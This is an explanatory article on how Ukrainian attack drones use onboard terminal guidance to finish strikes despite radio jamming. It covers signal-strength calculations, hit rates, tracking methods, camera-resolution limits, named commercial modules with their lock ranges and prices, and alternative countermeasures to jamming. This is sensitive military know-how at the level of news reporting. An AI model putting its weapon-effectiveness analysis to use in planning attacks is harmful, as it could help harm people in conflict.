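# Autonomous terminal guidance in Ukrainian attack drones: jamming and human control

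## Attack drones, radio links and jamming

Terminal guidance is automatic steering during the last part of a weapon's flight to its target. Guided missiles have used it for decades, and since 2023 Ukrainian companies have been putting a cheap form of it on small attack drones. The pilot selects an object in the camera picture, and an onboard computer then tracks it and steers the drone into it without needing the pilot's radio signal. The companies were responding to jamming, the transmission of radio noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. Jamming brings down a large share of the drones at the Ukrainian front that depend on a pilot. It is a form of electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment.

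BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) describes the Hornet, a drone with an AI targeting system trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military targets. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards an area over 100 miles away and let the software direct them onto targets there. The report covers jamming only briefly, in relation to the drone's radio link. It notes that the Hornet can reach its operators through the Starlink satellite network, which is more resistant to Russian jamming.

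Other outlets credit the software itself. Forces News, a British military broadcaster, reported in May 2026 that letting a drone fly itself over the last 500 metres "minimises the risk of jamming". A Reuters story in BusinessWorld in July 2024 went further, saying that a drone that no longer needs its pilot nullifies the effect of the jamming. Such reports can easily lead to the claim that these drones are immune to jamming, which is often accompanied by the claim that they are hard to shoot down. Testing either claim requires first understanding what a jammer does to an ordinary drone.

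### The drone and its links

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft whose pilot watches live video from its camera. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. His *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) describes a roughly square drone, seven to 12 inches on a side, with a propeller at each corner and an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms. It flies into its target and detonates, so each drone can attack only once. The design comes from hobby racing. It is agile but unstable, and it cannot really hover or linger above a target while the pilot decides what to do.

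Two radio links connect the pilot to the drone. The control link carries the pilot's stick movements to a receiver on the drone, and the video link carries the camera picture from a transmitter on the drone to the pilot's goggles. A pilot who loses the video link cannot see where the drone is going, even if it still responds to commands. If the control link fails, the pilot may still see the picture but cannot steer, and the drone either falls to the ground or continues in a straight line, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

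Flying straight on is seldom good enough. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and in that time a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres.

These links were unreliable even without enemy jamming. The drones that Jajcay flew used unencrypted analogue signals, and in busy sectors as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Using the same channel for two drones at once usually caused a crash, and Russian drones used these frequencies too.

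Satellite navigation is the third use of radio on many drones. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. These signals are so faint when they arrive that a jammer on the ground can easily drown them out, and a deceptive transmitter can imitate them to give the receiver a false position. Such interference did not much affect Jajcay's team, because its drones carried neither a satellite receiver nor a compass. The pilot steered by his knowledge of the terrain while a navigator, watching the video and the feeds of reconnaissance drones, told him where to go. Interference matters much more for mid-range strike drones, which hit targets from about 20 to over 200 kilometres behind the front, because a pilot cannot navigate that far by landmarks alone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, considers satellite navigation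 already impossible over Ukrainian territory, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

### Why the link fails near the target

An FPV drone can fly for several kilometres with a good signal and lose it in the final seconds, partly because of terrain. The pilot may be up to 10 kilometres away, and the radio links need a more or less clear line between his antenna and the drone. The drone has that line when it is high up, but terrain can block it as the drone descends to a target on the ground.

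On flat ground, a row of 15-metre trees 300 metres short of the target can obstruct the signal from a pilot whose antenna is close to the ground 10 kilometres away. The trees stand between the drone and the pilot once the drone has passed them and dropped below about 15 metres. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so the signal weakens before it disappears, but this happens when the pilot most needs fine control. Jajcay recalls that his team could not attack some targets because they were behind a hill or a tall building. Sometimes the pilot could fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there, but this made it much harder to hit a doorway or a basement entrance precisely.

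The other part of the trouble is the jammer, which usually sits at or near the thing it protects. A transmitter's power spreads out over an ever larger sphere, and the surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. Double the distance and a receiver picks up a quarter of the power. For a drone that hears both its pilot and a jammer, the comparison comes to this:

jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

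If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 200 metres from it and both transmit at the same power, the noise reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the commands. This is because the pilot is 50 times as far away as the jammer, and signal strength falls with the square of distance.

The drone's whole approach shows why the last few hundred metres are the problem. In the table, the pilot and jammer are 10.2 kilometres apart, and the drone flies straight from the pilot towards the jammer.

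| Distance to jammer | Distance to pilot | Jammer's signal relative to pilot's |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 km | 5.1 km | equal |
| 2 km | 8.2 km | about 17 times stronger |
| 1 km | 9.2 km | about 85 times stronger |
| 500 m | 9.7 km | about 380 times stronger |
| 200 m | 10 km | 2,500 times stronger |

In practice, a small jammer on a truck may be weaker than the pilot's transmitter, and it has to spread its noise over every frequency the drone might be using. Yet even with a tenth of the pilot's power on the drone's frequency, the jammer's signal would be 250 times stronger than the pilot's when the drone is 200 metres from the jammer. Ukrainian units can also reduce the jammer's advantage by flying a relay drone between the pilot and the attack drone. With transmitters of equal power, a relay two kilometres from the attack drone cuts the ratio from 2,500 to 100. Trees and folds in the ground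 weaken the distant pilot's signal but not the nearby jammer's, so in broken country the simple formula understates the jammer's advantage.

The video link's receiver is beside the pilot. A jammer at the target is about as far from the pilot's goggles as the drone is, so with equally powerful transmitters, the noise and the picture arrive at similar strength. This degrades the picture, but in this geometry a jammer guarding a single vehicle does more damage to the control link, where its noise is much stronger than the pilot's commands.

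Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, told Janes and other media in June 2024 that operators of drones with terminal guidance typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range in which Russian tactical electronic warfare tends to work. The computer therefore takes over at about the point where the pilot can expect to lose contact with the drone.

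### Russian jamming and the piloted drone

Early in the war jammers were scarce, and armies kept them for their most valuable equipment. By the autumn of 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, as Reuters reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* (2024). A jammer's protection, which soldiers and journalists describe as a dome, has no sharp edge. The noise gets steadily stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches, so a drone with a stronger link can get closer before losing contact.

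A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots might manage as little as 10 percent. Broader loss figures from earlier in the war are hard to use because the estimates differ tenfold and the higher one covers drones of every kind, lost to any cause. *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (Hudson and Khudov, 2023) gives a Ukrainian government estimate of about 1,000 drones destroyed each month and other estimates of 10,000. The higher number matches an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, cited in The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023).

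Jajcay's own count is more useful because it separates the causes of failure. In 43 percent of his team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy electronic warfare brought down 31 percent. Another three percent or so failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least three percent failed because of interference from another drone. In about ten percent, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not go off. If these categories do not overlap, the remaining tenth would include flat batteries, trees, power lines and misses. Jamming and radio interference account for about two thirds of the failures.

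These figures come from one team in one sector, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties behind the percentages. The 43 percent success rate also excludes strikes that higher command requested but the team declined because of weather, a technical fault or known interference. Counting those requests, Jajcay puts the success rate at 20 to 30 percent, which implies that the team declined between about a third and a half of all requests. Jamming caused some of those refusals, so the 31 percent figure understates its effect. *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) cites a Forbes report that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, and the excluded refusals may explain why that figure is higher.

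Ukrainian jamming also disrupted Ukrainian drones. Infantry and vehicle crews carried small portable jammers and switched them on when they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was. Planned jamming could keep the team's drones on the ground for hours. Russian operators had the same problem with their own jammers. Jajcay concluded that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" when jammers were present and running, and he blamed part of the 31 percent on commanders who insisted on flying anyway.

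His numbers also allow a rough estimate of what terminal guidance could add. Excluding the sorties that Russian jamming brought down, the team scored 43 hits in 69 flights, or 62 percent. If its drones had been immune to enemy jamming but otherwise the same, with the same dud warheads and flat batteries, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 percent.

### Ukraine's turn to terminal guidance, 2023 to 2026

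According to the military journalist David Axe in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), Ukrainian developers began work in mid-2023 on software that takes over from the operator when the command signal drops out. In July of that year, Hudson and Khudov reported a test in a field in rural Ukraine. Jamming cut the link to a drone carrying a bomb, and the drone accelerated towards its preselected target and destroyed it. Twist Robotics, a company in Lviv, showed them test videos of similar software for FPV drones. Ukraine's Defence Ministry gave drone companies access to Russian jamming technology to test against, an advantage few Western firms have. In most countries, a company needs a special licence even to switch on a jammer.

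A year later the software was in combat, in small numbers. Price was the obstacle, because thousands of FPV drones went to the front each week and a guidance system had to be cheap enough to lose with each one. In the autumn of 2024 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, told Reuters that domestic manufacturers offered several dozen systems and that the forces were using them in a targeted way, in special operations. One supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had sold over 15,000 units of its targeting software to drone makers and delivered more than 10,000. The Christian Science Monitor compared that with the four million drones a year that Ukraine said it could build. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024,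 a year in which the country built nearly two million drones. The two figures can't be added together, because one counts software units sold to manufacturers and the other counts drones bought by the military, but on either count the share was well under one percent.

Machine-learning drones had more trouble in the first half of 2025 than the sales figures suggest. A commander in Ukraine's National Guard reported mixed results from field tests, according to Euromaidan Press. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group that tracks the fighting daily, found that both armies had run into difficulties with these drones and had turned to producing more fibre-optic ones, which trail a cable in place of the radio link. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* (2025) reported Ukraine's claim that the drones that struck Russian aircraft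 at their bases in June 2025 used AI to find and hit their targets when they lost signal. It also cited the institute's assessment that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) nevertheless says that AI targeting arrived on FPV drones at large scale in 2025. Both accounts can be right if most of the growth came in the second half of the year, as reporting from the following winter suggests. In January 2026, *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (Charter 97, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that drones able to finish an attack without human intervention were increasingly being used at the front. Axe thinks the disillusion in Jajcay's essay was justified at the time, but that terminal guidance has since "largely solved" the jamming problem. That is a strong judgement, and Jajcay's service ended before he could have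 tested it.

Mid-range strike drones followed in 2026. The Hornet came from Perennial Autonomy, an American company formerly called Swift Beat. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the company, which agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that, by President Volodymyr Zelensky's account, Ukraine quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April, many of them on the roads that supply Russian troops. Short-range drones also kept spreading. By late October dozens of Ukrainian units were using one autonomous model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) notes that Russia was using AI-enabled drones against Ukraine.

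## How a drone follows a locked target

NPR watched a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone outside Kyiv for an October 2026 story. A pilot steered the drone, which carried no explosive, towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and a red flash on his video monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

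An armed drone goes through the same steps at the front, usually in worse conditions.

### From take-off to impact

A pilot flies the drone for most of the route. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, gives the Lupynis-10 a range of up to 30 kilometres and a speed of up to 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the full distance takes 22.5 minutes, including 22.5 seconds for the last 500 metres, where the computer takes over.

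Until then the pilot depends on the same radio links as any other FPV pilot. If jamming cuts him off, TFL-1, the guidance module inside the drone, can switch to a cruise mode that keeps the drone on its existing course until he regains control. VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a similar mode that holds altitude, speed and direction, according to CSIS. Cruise mode may carry the drone through a jammed area, but it doesn't steer toward a target, so the pilot still has to find one on the other side.

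A vehicle is hard to pick out on a small, grainy picture, so the software enlarges part of the picture. In *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), C. J. Chivers describes watching a test of Underdog, a guidance module that NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' drones. The test pilot, Janusz, slid a square cursor over a black SUV less than a mile away, and a steadied close-up of the car opened in a window in the corner of his screen. He then selected "pixel lock", NORDA's name for a target lock. The word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner, thin cross-hairs settled on the middle of the car, and Janusz lifted his hands from the controller.

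Screens differ from one maker to another, but the pilot selects a target in much the same way on all of them, by pointing at part of the picture. The target lock gives the computer a position in the image and the appearance of whatever is there. The computer doesn't need the target's map coordinates, and the simplest systems don't need to identify the type of object they are following.

Janusz's drone dived slowly from about 65 metres up and within seconds had almost reached the SUV's windscreen. He took back control, banked away and tried again from more than 150 metres. The driver manoeuvred for half an hour but couldn't shake the drone off. WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law run a similar test against an old Lada covered in protective metal nets. A green marker on the screen turned red, the drone dived, and the operator took over just before impact to save the Lada for the next run.

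Those pilots could break off because their radio links still worked. Chivers also describes a combat flight at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, where jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot named Lipa locked a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's company, onto the side of a building and released it with a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down, so Lipa could no longer have called it off, but it kept correcting its heading and speed until it hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, though it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

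### The loop between camera and propellers

After the lock, a short cycle repeats until the drone hits something or the pilot intervenes. The camera captures a new frame, and the tracking software finds the target in it. The steering software compares the target's position in the frame with where it should be, then changes the drone's tilt and thrust to reduce the difference. According to CSIS, TFL-1 uses one algorithm to track the target and another to manage the flight.

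All of this happens on board. The drone sends the camera's video to the pilot by radio, but it keeps following the target even if the video doesn't arrive. The computer also gets a cleaner image than the pilot, because it receives the image before the radio link adds any noise.

Real-time video requires at least 30 frames a second, according to CSIS. At that rate, a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 33 centimetres between frames, so the software need only search a small area around the truck's last position. The drone's own movement is a bigger problem. If its camera captures a 90-degree view in an image 640 pixels wide, each degree takes up about seven pixels. A gust that tilts the drone by one degree then shifts the whole scene by more than the width of a truck 500 metres away. Motion sensors on the drone can measure the tilt so the software can correct for it.

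The simplest steering rule is to keep the target in the middle of the picture and fly forward. This works well against a parked truck, but if the truck is crossing the drone's path, the drone keeps heading for the truck's current position and ends up curving in behind it. Guided missiles have long used a better rule. They aim far enough ahead that the direction to the target stays constant as the distance shrinks, which puts them on a collision course. In 2025, CSIS still listed software that anticipates a target's manoeuvres as a future improvement.

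The direction of the attack changes how long the loop has to run. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour gains on a truck doing 36 at only 44 kilometres an hour, so it takes about 41 seconds to close a gap of 500 metres from behind. Head-on, it takes less than 16 seconds. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported in July that TFL-1 could lock onto a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. A drone with the Lupynis-10's top speed could not catch such a vehicle from behind and would have to meet it from the front or the side.

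Aiming gets more precise as the drone approaches, but there is less time left to use that precision. One pixel of the example camera covers about 1.2 metres of the scene at a distance of 500 metres, and 25 centimetres at 100 metres. Drone operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably reach the tank but may miss its weakest point. With VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone towards a better spot during the dive.

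Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, considers steering a drone harder than getting it to see its target. He was talking about interceptor drones, which chase other aircraft at high speed, and said that control gets harder as speed increases. An attack on a truck is slower, but a gust near the ground can still carry the drone off course, and the algorithm cannot decide by itself to make a second pass, according to a Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison in Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*. In the NORDA test, Janusz brought the drone round for another run himself.

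### Following pixels and recognising vehicles

The loop works only as long as the software finds the right object in every frame. The less demanding way to do this is to save the patch of picture inside the lock and look for the closest match in the next frame. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this kind of targeting to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. This method needs little computing power and can follow almost anything with a distinct appearance, including a bunker entrance or a vehicle that nobody has photographed before.

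However, a saved patch contains only brightness and colour. When a truck drives into the shade, its pixels darken, and the patch may then match a sunlit stretch of road better than it matches the truck. When the truck passes behind a tree, leaves and branches replace part of the pattern. The closest match may then be the tree itself, which is at the truck's predicted position, in which case the drone flies into the tree while the truck drives on.

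The software has to update the patch every few frames because the truck grows in the picture as the drone gets closer. Updating also helps it cope with changing light. But each update can take in a little of the background, and over a 22-second approach at 30 frames a second, which is more than 600 frames, small errors can add up until the lock slides off the truck and onto the ground beside it. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, Azhnyuk described older systems as grabbing "a group of pixels" in the hope that it stays near the middle of the vehicle on the way in.

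Something like this may have happened to a Russian Lancet, a larger attack drone with an automatic lock. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites combat footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved just before impact and struck a pile of debris. Video alone can't establish what went wrong in the software, but a lock that slipped from the vehicle to nearby clutter would look much like this.

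Recognition, the assignment of an object to a class such as truck or tank, helps the software hold a target more reliably. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it can classify vehicles in new ones. If the training pictures include trucks in shade and trucks half hidden by branches, the network may be able to find a truck again from just a cab sticking out from behind a tree. It can also mark the vehicle's outline. CSIS reports that TFL-1 uses a separate neural network to refine the target's boundaries during the approach, and Azhnyuk says this lets the drone fly at the middle of the vehicle. He counts the ability to hold a target through shadows and treelines among the biggest changes in his software.

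Recognition alone can't keep a drone on its target, because it identifies only the type of object. If two similar trucks pass each other, the network detects two trucks, and only their positions and movements indicate which one the pilot chose. A good system therefore tracks the chosen object from frame to frame and uses recognition to correct the track when the object's appearance changes.

The public tests have been easy in this respect. Janusz's drone had to follow a lone SUV across open fields, in daylight and at low speed, with no branches or power lines in the way. Chivers points out that the software did not have to pick its target out of traffic or follow it past parked cars. NPR's test also used a single car on a dirt road. Technicians in Ukraine's National Guard who work with such weapons told Chivers that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled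 human control.

### Why distance matters

A vehicle takes up very little of the picture until the drone is close. A six-metre truck seen from the side at 500 metres spans about 0.69 degrees. The example camera has 640 pixels across 90 degrees, or 7.1 pixels per degree, so the truck is just under five pixels wide.

| Distance | Width of a six-metre vehicle in the image |
|---|---|
| 2,000 m | about 1 pixel |
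| 1,000 m | 2 to 3 pixels |
| 500 m | 5 pixels |
| 200 m | 12 pixels |
| 100 m | 24 pixels |
| 50 m | 49 pixels |

These figures assume that every pixel covers the same angle. With a lens that projects the scene onto a flat plane, a truck in the middle of the picture would be slightly smaller, about four pixels wide at 500 metres and 19 at 100. With either lens, the truck at 500 metres covers perhaps ten pixels in total, too few to show wheels, windows or a gun barrel that a network could recognise. A person half a metre wide would be two pixels across at 100 metres.

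Complaints from a Ukrainian developer are consistent with this calculation. The developer told the Ukrainian technology site Mezha that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres, and that homing worked poorly against moving targets. The Institute for the Study of War repeats the remark in its June 2025 assessment, so both sources rest on one person's testimony.

Companies can advertise locks at 1,000 or even 2,000 metres partly because following an object takes less detail than recognising it. The pilot may already know from a reconnaissance drone that there is a truck on the road, so he can lock onto a dark speck that no software could classify. If the speck stands out from its surroundings, the computer can follow it until it is recognisable as a truck.

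At 2,000 metres even this is implausible with the example camera, because the truck covers only about one pixel. A lock at that distance requires a sharper picture, a narrower view or a bigger target, such as a building 30 metres wide, which would cover about six pixels. CSIS says that lock ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and reach two kilometres only in optimal conditions.

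A camera with more pixels or a narrower view captures the target in more detail. Doubling the number of pixels across the same view would make the truck at 500 metres ten pixels wide instead of five. Narrowing the view from 90 degrees to 30 would make it about 15 pixels wide, and doing both would make it 29. The enlarged window on the pilot's screen adds no detail if it only magnifies the picture.

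Besides costing more, both improvements have drawbacks. With a narrow view, a gust or a sharp turn can more easily throw the target out of the frame, and the pilot sees less of the surroundings while searching. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction gives the computer four times as many to process.

A higher-resolution camera doesn't help if its view is obscured. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which an American reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car, and a cheap attack drone called the D4 used the pictures to find it. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car. A drone 500 metres from its target would not have time for such a long recovery, because it has only about 20 seconds before it reaches the target.

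### Small computers and grainy footage

Terminal guidance is most useful when a drone has lost its communications link, so the software can't rely on computing power in a remote data centre. It has to run on hardware that a small, disposable aircraft can carry. According to CSIS, the guidance modules are usually smaller than a bar of soap.

Processing speed is as much of a constraint as size. At 30 frames a second, the computer has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 74 centimetres in that time. If a more elaborate network needed a third of a second per frame, the drone would fly more than seven metres between corrections, more than the length of the target truck.

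Ukrainian developers have responded by keeping their networks small and specialised. Azhnyuk told NPR that his technology is very different from the AI in data centres and uses simple tools to recognise images. His head of testing listed only vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects as targets. CSIS found that such specialised models also analysed drone footage better than a single comprehensive one.

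The networks learned from combat video, which Ukraine has collected in huge amounts since February 2022. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that this footage came from "mostly analog, cheap cameras". In her view it is good enough to teach software to tell a tank from a person, but "not more than that". Distinguishing a soldier from a civilian, for example, remains unsolved.

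Low-quality footage can still be useful, because a network that will work with a cheap camera should be trained on images from cheap cameras. Ukraine's Defence Ministry lets vetted developers do this. According to CSIS, a drone maker can request footage that matches its product's camera type, resolution and flight altitude, and train its software on the ministry's protected platform. The ministry's team checks the results on a separate set of images. For a particular Russian tank, the set might include images of it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net.

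The weakness Bondar describes becomes more serious as the cameras improve. A sharper camera might reveal details that distinguish vehicle types, but a network can't learn those details from old recordings that never captured them. Developers would have to collect new footage, in addition to the retraining they already have to do because both armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

### TFL-1, Underdog and Bumblebee

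The three best-documented systems do broadly the same job. TFL-1 and Underdog are modules that drone manufacturers add to their own aircraft, while Bumblebee is a complete drone.

| System | Published function | Reported lock distance | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (The Fourth Law) | Tracks a chosen target, refines its outline and steers to impact | 500 m; up to 1,000 m in 2026 | About $50 to $100 for the module |
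| Underdog (NORDA Dynamics) | Tracks a chosen target and steers to impact; now includes recognition | 400 m at first; 2,000 m by summer 2025 | Not stated |
| Bumblebee (Perennial Autonomy) | Highlights possible targets, then steers to the one the operator chooses | Not stated | Not stated |

Nearly all of these figures come from the makers. *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* (Litnarovych) took its 500-metre figure for TFL-1 from a company release in July 2025, and NPR gave the same distance in October 2026. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres. DroneXL gives up to 1,000 metres for the Kolibri 10 Advance, a TAF Industries drone that carries the module. The figures are compatible if 1,000 metres is the system's maximum and 500 is closer to normal use.

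Underdog's range grew fivefold over five versions of its software, according to The New York Times. The test Chivers watched does not show whether 2,000 metres is realistic, because the SUV was less than a mile (1,600 metres) away. But the SUV was moving, and the lock held on every run he describes. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy* describes the 2026 product as offering both target recognition and terminal guidance, so NORDA, too, no longer relies on pixels alone.

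Bumblebee also uses recognition before the lock. A sales pamphlet summarised in January by DroneXL (2026) advertises software that highlights soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones before a human pilot spots them. A source close to the company gave a similar account in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), adding that the human operator chooses among the targets the AI identifies. Bumblebee also seems to have better electronics than its cheaper rivals. Russian specialists who took apart a damaged one reported chips and a motherboard "of the highest quality" in a technical report that Chivers cites.

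The Fourth Law told CSIS that its TFL-1 module costs around $50 to $100, and The Kyiv Independent twice put the price at roughly $70. The company says the module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a complete Lupynis-10 at 20,500 hryvnias, or about $480. If $70 of that pays for the module, the rest of the drone costs $410 and the module adds 17 percent, which is within the company's range.

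A thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat and so works at night, can cost far more than the guidance module. RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* prices the Lupynis-10 with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias. At the same exchange rate, that is about $640 more than the ordinary version, and the difference is roughly nine times the price of the guidance module.

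## What "immune to jamming" means

Once a drone has locked onto its target, it steers by its own camera and computer and no longer needs its radio receiver. It is immune to jamming in the sense that radio noise can't disrupt its steering between target lock and impact.

Keeping this immunity means using smaller, less capable software. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* points out that the most sophisticated AI models will probably need computing power from outside the drone, and would then depend on links that an enemy can jam.

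On a 20-kilometre flight, terminal guidance that takes over for the last 500 metres protects the drone from jamming for only 2.5 percent of the distance. That protection matters a lot because the radio link is weakest there, but the drone still has to fly the first 19.5 kilometres without it.

### Before the lock

The pilot of an FPV drone needs both of his radio links until the drone locks on to a target. He needs them to fly to the area, get a picture clear enough to find a target, and send his selection back to the drone. Jamming that breaks either link before the drone locks on can end the attack, because the computer has no target to follow.

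Ukrainian electronic warfare brought down a Russian FPV drone with terminal guidance in the Kherson region before it had reached its target and locked on, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. The drone survived the fall because its operator had forgotten to arm the charge, and the commander of the Birds of Magyar, a Ukrainian drone battalion, examined it in a video.

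Whether a pilot can lock on in time depends on how far the jamming reaches. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and large installations that disrupt much wider areas. Terminal guidance works best against the portable kind. If a pilot locks on from 500 metres and the jammer's radius is 300 metres, the drone is still 200 metres outside the jammed area, or nine seconds away at 80 kilometres an hour. It then guides itself across the remaining 300 metres in another 13.5 seconds.

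The margin disappears if the jammer reaches further. If it cuts the control link at 800 metres, which is within the range Bornyakov gave, a pilot whose system can lock only from 500 metres loses the link before locking on to the target. A longer lock distance therefore helps. In the earlier example with equally powerful transmitters, a pilot who can lock on from 1,000 metres instead of 500 needs a link that withstands less than a quarter of the noise.

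Jamming over a wide area is harder to get around. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it difficult to keep contact with drones after launch. The institute also cites a developer who said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that units struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. Cruise mode helps only if the pilot recovers the link on the far side of the jamming.

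### A strike in an intercepted recording

A recording of one Ukrainian drone's video feed shows how an attack can succeed despite a poor connection to the operator. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the feed, and the Telegram channel NIP Tysk published it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording, drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express.

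A signal-loss warning appears several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the drone locks on and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone then flies towards the locked point without further input.

The reported signal losses all came before the lock. The link kept dropping out and returning, but it worked long enough for the pilot to reach the target and confirm it. If it had stayed down, the computer would have had nothing to attack. The recording is therefore good evidence that terminal guidance can complete an attack when the link is intermittent. It is weaker evidence about the dive, because a drone under automatic control would fly the same way whether or not the link was working. Hills or trees, rather than jamming, could have caused some of the earlier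 losses.

Russian forces could record the intercepted picture only because the drone was still transmitting it. A drone that is immune to jamming can still reveal its presence through its radio transmissions, and an enemy who picks up an unprotected video signal sees what the pilot sees.

Ukrainian soldiers have described similar strikes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes one by Yasni Ochi, a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, which launched a drone about 20 kilometres from a Russian vehicle. The drone's link was poor, but it stayed locked on the target, and other drones confirmed the hit. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex about a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. Soldiers are more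 likely to tell journalists about successes than failures, so these cases can't show how often the method works.

### Other answers to jamming

Terminal guidance is one of several ways to deal with jamming, and each protects a different part of the flight.

| Method | Flight to the area | Finding and locking the target | Final approach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | No | No | Yes | About $50 to $100 for a module |
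| Changing frequencies | Partly | Partly | Weak close to a jammer | More complex radios |
| Starlink | Mostly | Mostly | Signal can drop in a dive | About $420 for a terminal |
| Visual navigation | Position only | No | No | Stored images and recognisable ground |
| Fibre-optic cable | Yes | Yes | Yes | A spool of over a kilogram, and limited range |

A radio that hops between frequencies forces the jammer to spread its power. If the link can use 50 channels and the jammer has to cover all of them with a transmitter as powerful as the pilot's, the noise on each channel is 50 times weaker. In the earlier example, the jammer's signal would then match the pilot's when the drone is about 1.3 kilometres from the jammer, instead of 5.1. This could allow a lock from 1,000 metres. But at 500 metres the noise is still more than seven times as strong as the commands, and at 200 metres it is 50 times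 as strong.

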